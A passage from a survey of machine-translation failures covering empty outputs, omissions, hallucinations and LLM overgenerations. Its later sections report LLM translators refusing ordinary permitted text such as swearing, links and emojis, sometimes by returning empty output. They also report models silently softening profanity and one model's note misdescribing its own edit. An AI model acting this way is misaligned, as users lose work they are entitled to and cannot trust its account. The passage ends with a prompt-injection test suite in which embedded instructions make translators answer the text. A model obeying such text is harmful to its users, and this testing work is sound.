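When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring an output at least a quarter as long as the source, many results were only slightly longer than that minimum. Dividing each translation's score by its length restored normal output lengths. Exact search with this correction was slower, and on the sentences for which they could run it, it scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. They concluded that the correction fixes the length but not the underlying model. The remaining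 gap is small, though, which fits Murray and Chiang's finding that most of the harm comes from length.

It is not obvious why a model would assign appreciable probability to an empty translation. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every pair with an empty side from their English–German training data, but with a beam of 512, about 52% of the outputs in each direction were still empty. Neural networks can also learn to regulate length. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work that found a single unit in a network that counted the source words during encoding and the output words during decoding.

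Shi and colleagues identified two causes of empty translations. The first is label smoothing, a common technique for preventing overconfidence. It trains the network to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the rest over the other tokens. Each correct token loses a little probability, and the losses add up over a sentence. In a German–English example with 20 words, smoothing lowered the log-probability of the full translation from about −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation fell only from −8.9 to −9.4, so it became more probable than the full one. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also reports that label smoothing usually increases how often the empty output scores higher than the beam search result. But when Shi and colleagues trained without label smoothing, 43% of the German–English outputs were still empty.

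The second cause is that the same end marker closes every sentence, whatever its length. The marker appears in many positions in the training data, so the network gives it some probability everywhere, including at the start. Shi and colleagues replaced it with a separate marker for each sentence length, and the share of empty outputs dropped from 52.5% to 2.5% for German–English. The outputs were still only 74% as long as the references, so some of the bias towards short translations remained.

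The share of empty outputs also depended on the languages. Between Chinese and Japanese, it was at most 3% even with the ordinary marker. Shi and colleagues attribute this to sentence lengths being easier to predict from the source in that data than in the English–German data.

### Is the most probable translation worth finding?

Stahlberg and Byrne regarded the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to searching for the single most probable output. Most sentences have a huge number of acceptable translations, and the probability is divided among them. The empty translation has no near-equivalents, so it can be more probable than any one good translation even when it is far less probable than all the good ones together.

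Eikema and Aziz examined the whole range of outputs by drawing random samples, choosing each token according to its probability. Their systems translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The samples were about as long as human translations of the same sentences, whereas beam search usually produced shorter ones. They also drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence. The empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of the sentences, depending on the language pair, and for those sentences it appeared about 1.2 times in the 1,000 samples on average.

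Random samples are not good translations, however. For German and English news, they scored 23.6 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, while beam search scored 37.1. Eikema and Aziz therefore proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws 30 samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty output resembles none of the rest, so it is unlikely to be chosen. This method scored 34.4 for German and English, still below beam search, but for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, it averaged 26.0 to beam search's 24.3.

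Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found further evidence for this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. They trained the same kind of Transformer to translate and to correct grammar. Most sentences have many translations, but a faulty sentence has few reasonable corrections, and the most probable correction had 40% of the total probability on average. Translation quality dropped sharply as the beam grew wider than 4, while grammar correction did not get worse with a wider beam. The design of the network can't explain this difference, since both tasks used the same one.

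These results counter the claim that the models have learned to translate sentences with nothing, but they don't rule out a fault in the models. A blank is never a correct translation of a news sentence, even if it appears only about once in 1,000 samples, and Shi and colleagues removed most of the blanks by using separate end markers, without changing the search. Eikema and Aziz say only that the search for the most probable output is "at least partially responsible" for the known failures.

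### Do language models share the defect?

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters. They first reproduced the earlier result with a Chinese–English encoder-decoder translator, whose most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. They then gave 1,000 instructions to LLaMA, a language model from Meta, and to two versions that other researchers had trained further to follow instructions.

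| Model | Most probable output was empty |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | 16.0% |
| Guanaco | 7.7% |

Language models can have the same defect, and training on complete answers greatly reduces it. The instructions were general requests, not translation tasks, so the percentages do not measure how often an LLM translator would rate an empty translation highest. Current models are also much larger and have had far more training on complete answers.

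Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a model that perfectly reproduced its training data could rate an empty output as more probable than any good translation. Suppose that a sentence has a million equally good translations and that one training example in 100,000 is blank by mistake. A perfect model would give the blank a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each good translation about 1 in a million. The blank would be ten times as probable as any single good translation, but a random sample would almost never produce it. Longer texts have more possible translations, so even rarer mistakes could have the same effect. This can't be the whole explanation, since Shi and colleagues still found the defect after removing all the empty examples, but it suggests that better training alone might not remove the defect.

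A milder version of the same problem affects non-empty outputs. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of each length for a Chinese sentence about a bomb attack in Thailand. The empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91, "Four people died" had −9.22, and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" had −9.60. "Four people died" is fluent but leaves out the bomb, the country and the tourists, and the model gave it a higher probability than the complete translation.

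The defect matters only if the software looks for high-probability outputs. According to Yoshida and colleagues, most text generation now uses sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) advises against seeking the most probable text at all, though to avoid flat and repetitive writing rather than missing content. Where LLM translators do use beam search, the old decline with wider beams may not appear. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested Llama 2, a later Meta model, after further training on 100,000 translations from German into English. Wider beams raised BLEU and made little difference to COMET.

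Search can still contribute to smaller omissions. Shao and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to translate from Chinese into English and decoded with a beam of 5, dividing each candidate's score by its length. The model left content out of 9.7% of 300 sentences. Strengthening the penalty for stopping early reduced this to 6.7%, so the scoring rule accounts for some of the omissions, but most remained. Shao and colleagues explain that the penalty only affects the ranking of finished candidates, and the beam may already have discarded the complete translation by then.

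### Omissions in the training data

Training makes a neural translator more likely to produce the translations in its data, even when they are incomplete. *Detecting Fine-Grained Cross-Lingual Semantic Divergences without Supervision by Learning to Rank* (2020) gives an artificial example that pairs a French sentence ending "you can see how weak they are" with an English one that stops at "you can see from this". Training on this pair pushes a French–English system to end its translation before the last clause. If many pairs have similar gaps, the system could learn to make such omissions regularly.

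Large collections of translations contain many faulty sentence pairs because software usually gathers the text from the web and matches the sentences automatically. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, checked 200 German–English pairs from an unfiltered web collection. In 41% of them, the two sentences were not translations of each other, and only 23% were acceptable. Developers normally filter such data before training, but Meng, Wu and Monz (2024), in *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, found that widely used filters have limited success against mismatched sentences.

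Partial mismatches are harder to catch. *Beyond Noise* (Briakou and Carpuat, 2021) cites an earlier check that found small differences in meaning in 40% of a sample of French–English pairs from Wikipedia. *Identifying Semantic Divergences in Parallel Text without Annotations* (2018) notes that even correct translations do not always have the same meaning as their source.

Neural systems can learn from faulty training data to leave text untranslated. Khayrallah and Koehn added training pairs in which the German source was copied as its own translation. When these pairs equalled 20% of the original data, 60% of the neural system's outputs were exact copies of the input, while a phrase-based system copied at most one sentence. Randomly mismatched pairs did much less harm. Even when there were as many of them as good pairs, the neural system lost only 1.9 BLEU and the phrase-based system 0.6.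 A likely reason is that copying, unlike random pairing, is a consistent pattern that a network can learn.

An omission falls between the two, since the rest of the sentence is a normal translation. Briakou and Carpuat came closest to testing the effect of omissions in training data. They deleted random phrases from one side or the other of French–English pairs that a classifier had judged equivalent. BLEU fell from 30.9 to 29.0 when they damaged half of the pairs, and to 27.5 when they damaged all of them. But the outputs became longer than the references, partly because the systems got stuck in repetitive loops. The deletions affected both languages, so some pairs would have taught the system to leave content out and others to add it. Briakou and Carpuat did not count omissions in the outputs, and their results don't establish that incomplete training translations cause them.

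Shao and colleagues' artificial language offers a clue about how training data and search might interact. It had three words, and a correct translation repeated the source. One word's translation was fairly predictable in the training data, while another's varied a lot. The researchers also distorted 15% of the word translations in the training data, half by dropping the word and half by doubling it.

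The trained system produced translations that were too short for 53 of 1,000 test sentences and too long for only 12. The training data contained as many doubled words as dropped ones, so the data alone can't easily explain the imbalance. The scoring rule is a plausible cause. The short outputs tended to come from sentences where the unpredictable word appeared more often. In a second test, on texts of several sentences, 27 outputs were missing a sentence, and in 17 of them it was the last one. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison system on undistorted data, so it is unclear how many of these omissions would have occurred without the dropped words.

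## Why do neural translators produce text unrelated to the source?

A decoder trained on millions of translations has learned which words tend to follow which in the target language, much like a language model, which can continue a text without any source. When the encoder's representation of the source sentence gives little useful guidance, the probabilities of the possible next tokens still add up to 1, so the search still finds a likely word at each step, and the earlier output is enough to keep the sentence fluent.

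This explains how a translation can be unrelated to its source, but not why the source loses its influence on some sentences and not others. Researchers have proposed several causes, some of which conflict.

### Exposure bias

In standard training, the network predicts each token of a human translation from the source and the preceding tokens of that translation. If it gets the third token wrong, it still predicts the fourth from the correct third. In use, the network has no human translation to follow, so it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A network trained only to continue correct text may learn to rely too heavily on the earlier output.

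*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucinations, using the medical training data and unfamiliar test texts from Müller and colleagues. Given the Koran line "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to the deniers"), the model produced "Do not drive or use machines." "Do not" is a reasonable start to the translation, but the rest is a common way to continue those words in a medicine leaflet.

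To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich gave the systems further training with a method called minimum risk training. The system writes several translations of each training sentence itself (four in this experiment), and software scores each one against the human translation. Training then lowers the expected error, or risk:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

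Here $\tilde{y}$ is one of the system's candidate translations of the source $x$, and $P(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ is its probability, rescaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. $\Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$ is its error compared with the human translation $y$, measured as 1 minus a version of BLEU. Suppose the four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and errors of 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The risk is 0.70. Moving 0.2 of the probability from the first candidate to the second lowers it to 0.62. Because the system trains on its own output, it also learns from sentences that start badly.

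Two native German speakers then rated 500 of each system's translations of unfamiliar text, using Müller and colleagues' definition of a hallucination (a translation that is at least partly fluent but inadequate).

| System | Hallucinations before | Hallucinations after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 35% | 29% | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| With label smoothing | 33% | 26% | 11.2 | 12.0 |

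The reductions were statistically significant, but about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. Wang and Sennrich concluded that exposure bias partly causes hallucinations. This conclusion may be slightly too specific, since minimum risk training also replaces a token-by-token target with a score for the whole translation, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

A second test showed how one bad start could lead to a whole unrelated sentence. Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the system gave to the correct translation of an unfamiliar sentence, and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two had similar probabilities, so once a hallucination got past the opening words, the rest of it was about as probable as the rest of a correct translation.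 Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two. On medical text, the correct opening was more probable than the random one by a much larger margin, which helps to explain why only 1% to 2% of translations of medical text were hallucinations.

A search with a wider beam is more likely to keep a translation that starts badly. For the system with label smoothing, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with a beam of 1 to 33% with a beam of 4 and 39% with a beam of 50. After minimum risk training, the rates were 24%, 26% and 32%. Wide beams can therefore increase hallucination as well as favour translations that are too short.

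Some researchers doubt that exposure bias matters much in practice. Wang and Sennrich cite earlier work arguing that the literature overstates how far errors spread through a sentence, and that linguistic features explain part of the drop in accuracy towards the end. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that the mismatch does affect attention in a larger translator, NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder model from Meta that covers about 200 languages. A measure of similarity between its attention patterns differed by 16.9 percentage points depending on whether the model was continuing correct text or its own output. This difference does not show whether the model hallucinated more often.

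### How much the output depends on the source

If hallucinating systems depend too heavily on their earlier output, it should be possible to measure this directly. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a technique called layerwise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the token that the system has predicted and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the units of the layer below according to how much each one contributed. The total stays the same throughout, so every source token and every earlier output token ends up with a share of the prediction:

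$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{earlier output}) = 1$$

$R_t(\text{source})$ is the sum of the source tokens' shares at output step $t$. If it is 0.7 when a system writes "tablets", the English words before "tablets" account for the other 0.3. The source's share normally falls as the translation gets longer.

Voita and colleagues gave an English–French system the beginning of an unrelated French sentence and had it predict what came next. The source sentence's share of the influence on the predictions dropped sharply at every position, even when the unrelated beginning was one token long. With these random beginnings, a system trained with minimum risk training had the highest source share of those they compared. Replacing 10% of the target words at random during training also raised the source share, while doing the same to the source words lowered it. Systems trained on more data, up to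 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source.

These results support Wang and Sennrich's account, but the system had not produced the unrelated French itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, applied the same technique to a system's own output. They took English sentences that a strong English–Chinese Transformer translated well, then misspelled or capitalised some words, or inserted a token at the start. This gave them 2,200 pairs, each a good translation of the original sentence and a hallucinated translation of the altered one.

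They tested three ideas about what goes wrong:

- the source contributes too little in total
- only a few source tokens contribute
- the same source tokens contribute at every step

The first idea failed, because the source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, by about 0.1. The other two held, the third most clearly. In a good translation of the invented German sentence about the doctor, the main contribution would move from "Ärztin" to "Patienten" to "Tabletten" as the English progressed. In a hallucination, the contributions stayed much the same from one output word to the next and were concentrated on a few tokens near the start of the source. If the source has the same influence at every step, it can't indicate which word should come next, however large its total share is.

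Xu and colleagues measured how static the contributions were by comparing their distribution across neighbouring stretches of output. Hallucinations scored 3.2 standard deviations higher than good translations when the output was repetitive, and 2.2 higher when it was not. A classifier built on these patterns also detected hallucinations in unaltered text, so the patterns are not just caused by the misspellings.

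The studies disagree about how much a hallucinating system uses the source overall. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) traced contributions with a different method from Voita and colleagues but also found that a hallucinating system largely ignored the source. The disagreement may come from how the researchers provoked hallucinations. Both studies that found low source use altered the earlier output, in the 2022 case by adding a token that stands for an unknown word. Xu and colleagues, whose results differed, altered only the source. The two methods may trigger different kinds of failure, and natural hallucinations on clean text could involve either.

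Older evidence on this question is weaker because it came from attention weights. Several researchers had noticed that hallucinating systems directed most of their attention to the end-of-source marker, but Xu and colleagues found that this marker contributed slightly less to hallucinations (10.8% of the source's contribution) than to good translations (11.2%). Attention weights can also mislead in multilingual systems. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* found that the language tag in NLLB-200 received roughly 40% to 45% of the attention for all four languages examined, which hid the differences between them.

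These observations describe what a network does while it hallucinates, but they don't explain why it starts. The static pattern could be a cause, or it could result from an earlier failure to interpret the source.

### Encoder or decoder?

In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) looked for the part of the network where errors first arise. They froze a trained English–German Transformer and recorded the numbers it computed at each layer. They then trained a small add-on to predict the words of the human translation from the encoder's numbers alone. If a layer represents the source well, the predictions should be fairly accurate.

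They tested this on 7,883 sentences from TED talks and counted 652 as hallucinations because the output shared almost nothing with the reference. The first row of the table is for the embeddings, the numbers the encoder assigns to each token before using any context.

| Where the numbers come from | Accuracy, all sentences | Accuracy, hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 39.0% | 28.6% |
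| Last encoder layer | 43.4% | 31.5% |
| Last decoder layer | 68.0% | 55.3% |

A gap of about 10 points already existed at the embeddings, before the encoder's layers, and grew only slightly after that. Yan and colleagues therefore pointed to the encoder, especially its embeddings. They also implicated cross-attention, the part of the decoder that draws on the source, because the gap nearly vanished when they removed it from one of the upper decoder layers. Removing self-attention, which draws on the earlier output, did not eliminate the gap, so they concluded that self-attention was not at fault.

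That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucinating systems depend too heavily on their earlier output, but the evidence for the conclusion is weak. Without cross-attention, the last decoder layer's accuracy fell to 5.4% on all sentences and 4.6% on hallucinated ones, so low that there was little room for a gap between the two. Removing self-attention from the same layer also narrowed the gap, from 12.7 points to 6.4.

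The choice of sentences is also a problem. Yan and colleagues counted an output as a hallucination if it had little overlap with the human translation, then tested how well the network's internal values predicted the words of that same translation. A very free human translation would score badly on both measures even if the encoder had represented the source perfectly. Sentences full of rare words would also have weak embeddings and poor translations. The study shows that hallucinations occur alongside weak source representations, as one would expect if a poor signal from the encoder left the decoder to continue by itself, but it does not establish which comes first.

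### Memorised sentences

Raunak and colleagues looked for the origin of the weakness in the training data. A network learns most sentences from patterns that many examples share, but it may learn a very unusual one only by memorising it. To tell the two apart, they trained ten Transformers on different random subsets of a German–English collection of TED talks. Each subset contained about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs, so every pair was in the training data of some systems and missing from that of others. The memorisation value of a pair is the difference that its presence made:

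$$\text{mem}(i) = \overline{M}_{\text{with } i} - \overline{M}_{\text{without } i}$$

$\overline{M}_{\text{with } i}$ is the average score for translating sentence $i$ among the systems that had trained on it, and $\overline{M}_{\text{without } i}$ is the average among those that had not. The score measures how many short sequences of characters the output shares with the reference. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.30, the memorisation value is the difference, 0.65. One of the highest values, 0.94, belonged to "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", which a system would not learn from any other sentence.

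The researchers took the 100 sentences with the highest memorisation values and 100 random others, then added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each sentence. At least one of these words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the random ones. Across all combinations of word and sentence, there were 431 hallucinations in the memorised group and 1 in the random group.

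The size of the difference depends on how one measures memorisation. Using BLEU, 42 memorised sentences and 2 random ones produced hallucinations. When only an exact match with the reference counted as a success, the figures were 8 and 4. The result is also a correlation, since nobody varied how memorised a sentence was while keeping its wording the same. Many of the highly memorised sentences contain repeated words, arithmetic or stray punctuation, and that alone might make them prone to hallucination. One possible explanation is that the system has learned to associate the exact string with a stored translation, so adding a word breaks the association and leaves the system with little other information to use.

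### Mismatched training pairs

Raunak and colleagues' other experiment provides stronger evidence because they changed the cause and observed the effect. They added about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the 160,000 TED pairs, roughly 12% of the total, and trained a new system for each of four kinds of mismatch. They then tested every system on the same 21 source sentences. The systems in the last two rows of the table had seen these sentences in training, paired with wrong translations, while the other systems had not seen them.

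| Mismatched pairs added | German–English outputs | English–German outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 sources, each with a different translation | 7 hallucinations, none oscillatory | 3 hallucinations, none oscillatory |
| 21,000 sources that share 21 translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 copied from training | 2 hallucinations, both copied from training |
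| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different translations | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 10 oscillatory hallucinations |
| 21 sources, each with one wrong translation repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced | All 21 wrong translations reproduced |

Detached hallucinations came mainly from the two patterns with many different sources. When thousands of sources shared a few translations, the system learned to produce those translations for other sentences too. Given a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future, it wrote that a football player had never experienced a victory like this. Web-collected data could contain this pattern if, for example, matching software paired one cookie notice with many different sentences.

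Oscillatory output came mainly from sources with many contradictory translations. For the same German sentence, that system wrote "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", then said that the world "has been in the past". A thousand unrelated translations may give the system no consistent clue to the next word, leaving it with only very common English word sequences. Raunak and colleagues suggested that contradictory translations make the decoder unstable, but did not test this.

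The noise barely affected BLEU on the normal German–English test set. Scores were between 33.3 and 34.0 with added noise and 33.7 without it. Khayrallah and Koehn also found that randomly mismatched pairs do little damage to BLEU. A developer who checked only the average score would therefore probably miss the problem.

The experiment shows that mismatched pairs can cause hallucinations, and that different mismatches cause different kinds. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do so in practice. There were only 21 test sentences, the effect on detached hallucinations was much weaker from English into German, and repeating a sentence 1,000 times is extreme. Mismatched pairs are common, though. Meng and colleagues cite a check of two already filtered web-mined collections, which found that more than half of the pairs were faulty, mostly because the two sides did not match.

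### Systems that learn from other systems

Developers often train translators partly on machine output, and the translators can learn hallucinations from it. In back-translation, a system translates ordinary text from the target language into the source language, and the developer adds the resulting pairs to the training data. In distillation, a large "teacher" system translates the source side of the training data, and a smaller "student" system learns from those translations instead of the human ones.

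Raunak and colleagues used their noisy systems for both purposes and estimated how many hallucinations ended up in the new data. Their software counted an output only if it was among the 1% least similar to its source and was also either repetitive or identical to the output for another source. They back-translated a million English sentences, so the count for each system could not exceed 10,000. The system trained on shared translations produced 7,280 suspected hallucinations, the one trained on randomly mismatched pairs produced 5,009, and the other two produced 3 and 12. The researchers reported no figure for a system without added noise.

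The original human translations of the TED talks contained 41 suspected hallucinations. Distillation from a teacher without added noise nearly tripled the count, to 120. The teacher trained on shared translations raised it to 688, while the other noisy teachers produced between 119 and 136, about as many as the clean one.

These figures describe only the training data. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) tested the trained systems, using much larger collections of 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. In five translation directions, they compared students with systems of the same size trained on the original human translations. On average, the students produced 31% more oscillatory hallucinations, though there was no increase for Polish–English. The students also produced 13.8% more detached hallucinations,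 which the researchers estimated by counting translations that a system gave for at least five different sources. Both percentages are relative increases in errors that users would rarely see.

The students also memorised more. Dankers and Raunak looked for training examples where a system still produced the full memorised translation after at least a quarter of the source was removed. When the part about football was cut from a Polish phrase, leaving only the team of Trinidad and Tobago, a student still wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Such cases made up a 57% larger share of the examples that students reproduced exactly, even though only about 18% of the original translations were unchanged in the teachers' output.

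When Dankers and Raunak briefly trained the teachers further on 500,000 good examples, oscillatory hallucinations in the students fell by 59%, whereas training on random examples raised them by about 10%. Students also translated poor-quality training sentences better than the comparison systems did, so distillation corrects some errors while spreading others. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that giving students several of the teacher's translations for each sentence, rather than one, usually reduced hallucinations. The exception was English–Bambara, where the teacher was particularly poor.

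### Tests on large language models

Nearly all of these experiments used encoder-decoder translators that are tiny by current standards. Raunak and colleagues' 2021 systems had 42 million parameters, while a fairly small Llama 2 model that researchers have used for similar tests has 7 billion. An LLM translator also has no separate encoder, so its design doesn't distinguish the source from the instruction and the earlier output.

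In *Paying More Attention to Source Context*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes LLM translators prone to follow their own output. They gave a chat version of Llama 2 a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry". The model wrote "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The first word of that output, "Sorry", contributed heavily to almost every later word.

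They tried to correct this in three ways: by increasing the attention to the source, by hiding some of the earlier output during further training, and by changing how the model scores each token:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{source, earlier output}) - \alpha \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{earlier output})$$

The first term is the usual score. The second is the token's score when the model sees the earlier output but not the source, and $\alpha$ weights it. "AI" is a likely word after "Sorry, I'm just an" with or without the Chinese sentence, so its score drops. This is close to a direct test of the idea that the model continues the text as a plain language model would.

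Each method reduced the hallucination rate by a factor of at least 2.5 on 100 sentences for which the original model had produced suspicious translations, 64 of them hallucinations. This experiment intervened on an LLM translator, but it is not conclusive. Ordinary further training on good translations worked about as well as the two methods that need no training. Zhang and colleagues had also picked sentences that the original model translated badly, so almost any change to the model would have lowered the rate somewhat. They tested a standard remedy for exposure bias, which mixes a model's own predictions into the text it continues during training. It raised BLEU by about half a point on average over ordinary further training, but they did not report its effect on hallucinations.

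The evidence on source contribution is as mixed for LLM translators as for older systems. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave models five example translations in the prompt before the sentence to translate. In Tower, a version of Llama 2 further trained on translations and other multilingual text, a low source contribution was closely associated with detached hallucinations. In Llama 2 itself, a low contribution predicted them barely better than chance. The likely reason is that Tower's hallucinations were mostly exact copies of an example in the prompt. Encoder-decoder translators cannot make this error because they have no examples to copy. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) reports that when LLM translators received an explanation of an idiom along with the source, their attention shifted from the idiom to the explanation,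 even when the explanation was deliberately wrong.

Exposure bias also occurs in recent language models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) studied reasoning rather than translation, and found that a student model trained only on a teacher's reasoning accumulated errors when it had to continue from its own.

Tests of noise and memorisation in LLM translators have so far measured quality more than hallucinations. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, found that Llama 2 could translate in 11 directions after further training on just 32 sentence pairs. It must have learned most of what it needed beforehand, so faulty pairs in the later training have a different role from those in Raunak and colleagues' experiment. Errors on the target side still did harm, though less in languages that Llama 2 had seen little of.

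Memorisation may improve an LLM's scores. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested LLMs on two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. They scored higher on the work for which the researchers had two published translations as references. On explanatory passages, people rated the translations of the two works nearly equally, but a large gap in BLEU remained, which would be expected if the models were partly repeating published wording. The study describes this as consistent with memorisation but not proof of it, and it did not test whether a small change to a memorised passage would make the translation collapse.

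## In what new ways do large language models depart from the source?

An encoder-decoder translator translates whatever text it receives. An LLM translator has to identify from its prompt that the task is translation and which part to translate, then write in the right language. Most of these models have also been trained as assistants to answer questions, explain their choices and decline some requests, and they can do any of these in place of translating.

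Vasileva and Sim, of the commercial translation provider Language Weaver, sort overgenerations into four classes by how much of the output has no basis in the source.

| Class | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Words repeated to an extreme | The Italian for "wait", dozens of times |
| Detached | All or almost all of the text is absent from the source | An apology for not translating a sentence into Russian |
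| Partially detached | A translation plus a chunk of extra text | A translation that begins "Translation into Italian:" |
| Minimally detached | A largely correct translation with a couple of extra words | "A breathtaking view of the sea" for "a view of the sea" |

The first two classes come from research on older systems, but the detached class now covers refusals and comments as well as sentences on an unrelated subject. The classes are based on the amount of unsupported text, not its cause or the harm it does. If the model returns a source sentence untranslated, the output doesn't fit any of them well, because everything in it comes from the source.

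Vasileva and Sim found 54 overgenerations, mostly refusals and comments, in a set of 4,901 translations from English into Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The set included only translations that had scored between 0 and 10 out of 100, where the researchers expected to find failures, and translations with a perfect 100, chosen as examples of good output. The 1.1% rate in this set therefore does not show how often the models overgenerated overall.

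### Refusals and comments

In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the output of eight general LLMs for WMT 2024, an annual machine translation competition. They used one of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to flag refusals, alternative translations and added comments, and a manual check found that about 90% of the flags were correct. Depending on the target language, between 5% and 13% of source segments led at least one model to produce such output. The rate for any single model was therefore lower, and it was close to zero for GPT-4 and Aya 23.

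Refusals were the most common form. Some models declined to translate text that seemed harmful, offensive or protected by copyright, and others wouldn't translate links, emojis or code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to safety and copyright. When given a line of dialogue in which a character swears about alarm clocks, it replied in German that it couldn't translate direct quotations or song lyrics, and offered a summary instead. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for only 3%, so a test on news alone would have missed nearly all of them.

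Phi-3 Medium and Aya 23 sometimes refused to translate by returning an empty output, without explanation. An LLM's empty output can therefore have a different cause from the empty translations that exact search finds in older systems.

Models mostly added comments when the source was short and lacked context. In 83% of these cases, the model offered several translations. For "more miniature stuff", Gemini 1.5 Pro gave two German versions and explained that one was more colloquial. That is a reasonable response to an ambiguous phrase, but software needs a single translation to pass on.

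Other comments accompanied real errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the dollar sign in a price of $699 to a euro sign and explained the change in a note. The new price is wrong, but the note gives the reader a chance to catch it. A model's account of its own translation can also be unreliable, as when the same model added that it had kept the hashtag "#firetemple" in English, although its translation had put the hashtag into Japanese.

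Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, tested LLMs on posts from social media and discussion forums, which contain a lot of slang and swearing. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from 2024, refused to translate up to 3% of the texts by default. With guidelines in the prompt to keep profanity, it refused up to 8%, so an instruction to translate swear words faithfully can apparently make a refusal more likely.

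Nishimwe and colleagues also describe what they call censoring, where a system softens the language of the source. For example, it might turn a football fan's joke about having nearly "killed myself" over a boring game into one about having "harmed myself". The human translators of all four collections in the study kept open profanity, so softening it would be an error by their standards. Censoring is harder to notice than a refusal because the output still looks like a complete translation.

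### Small plausible additions

When an LLM added a mention of North Korea to a sentence about a missile programme, it produced a minimally detached overgeneration. Most of Vasileva and Sim's other examples are less sensitive. In English–Italian output from 2023, a "large, color screen" became large and bright, and the model added "please" to a blunt request to show the newest comments first. Advertisements often describe sea views as breathtaking and screens as bright, so the model may have completed a familiar phrase.

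This set of 197 segments, which translators had annotated with comments, yielded 22 overgenerations. This count is not a rate either. None of the additions would look odd to an Italian reader, but some would matter to a customer who had bought the screen.

Larger additions have reached Wikipedia. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate articles using LLMs. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new, unsourced sentences. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book that didn't mention the family.

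These errors may not all come from translation. The contractors pasted text into chatbots, and one set of instructions had them look for changes that made an article easier to read, which may lead a model to rewrite the text. Some contributors had poor English and did not check their work. Lebleu's check showed that the errors were not confined to a few cases picked for effect, but it was too small to give a reliable rate.

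### Answering the text instead of translating it

A source text can contain a question or an instruction, and an LLM translator may respond to it. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested this on the systems in WMT 2024. They gave each system questions to translate, first alone and then with added wording meant to make the system answer them. GPT-4o mini judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else.

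General LLMs translated 92% of plain questions, and the judge labelled 6% of the outputs as answers. That share was almost the same for every other kind of system, so many of these labels may be the judge's mistakes. When a direct instruction to answer came before the question, general LLMs translated only 48% and answered 46%. LLMs with further training in translation answered 26%, and commercial online services answered 14%. The share of general LLM outputs in the correct language also fell, from 99% to 73%.

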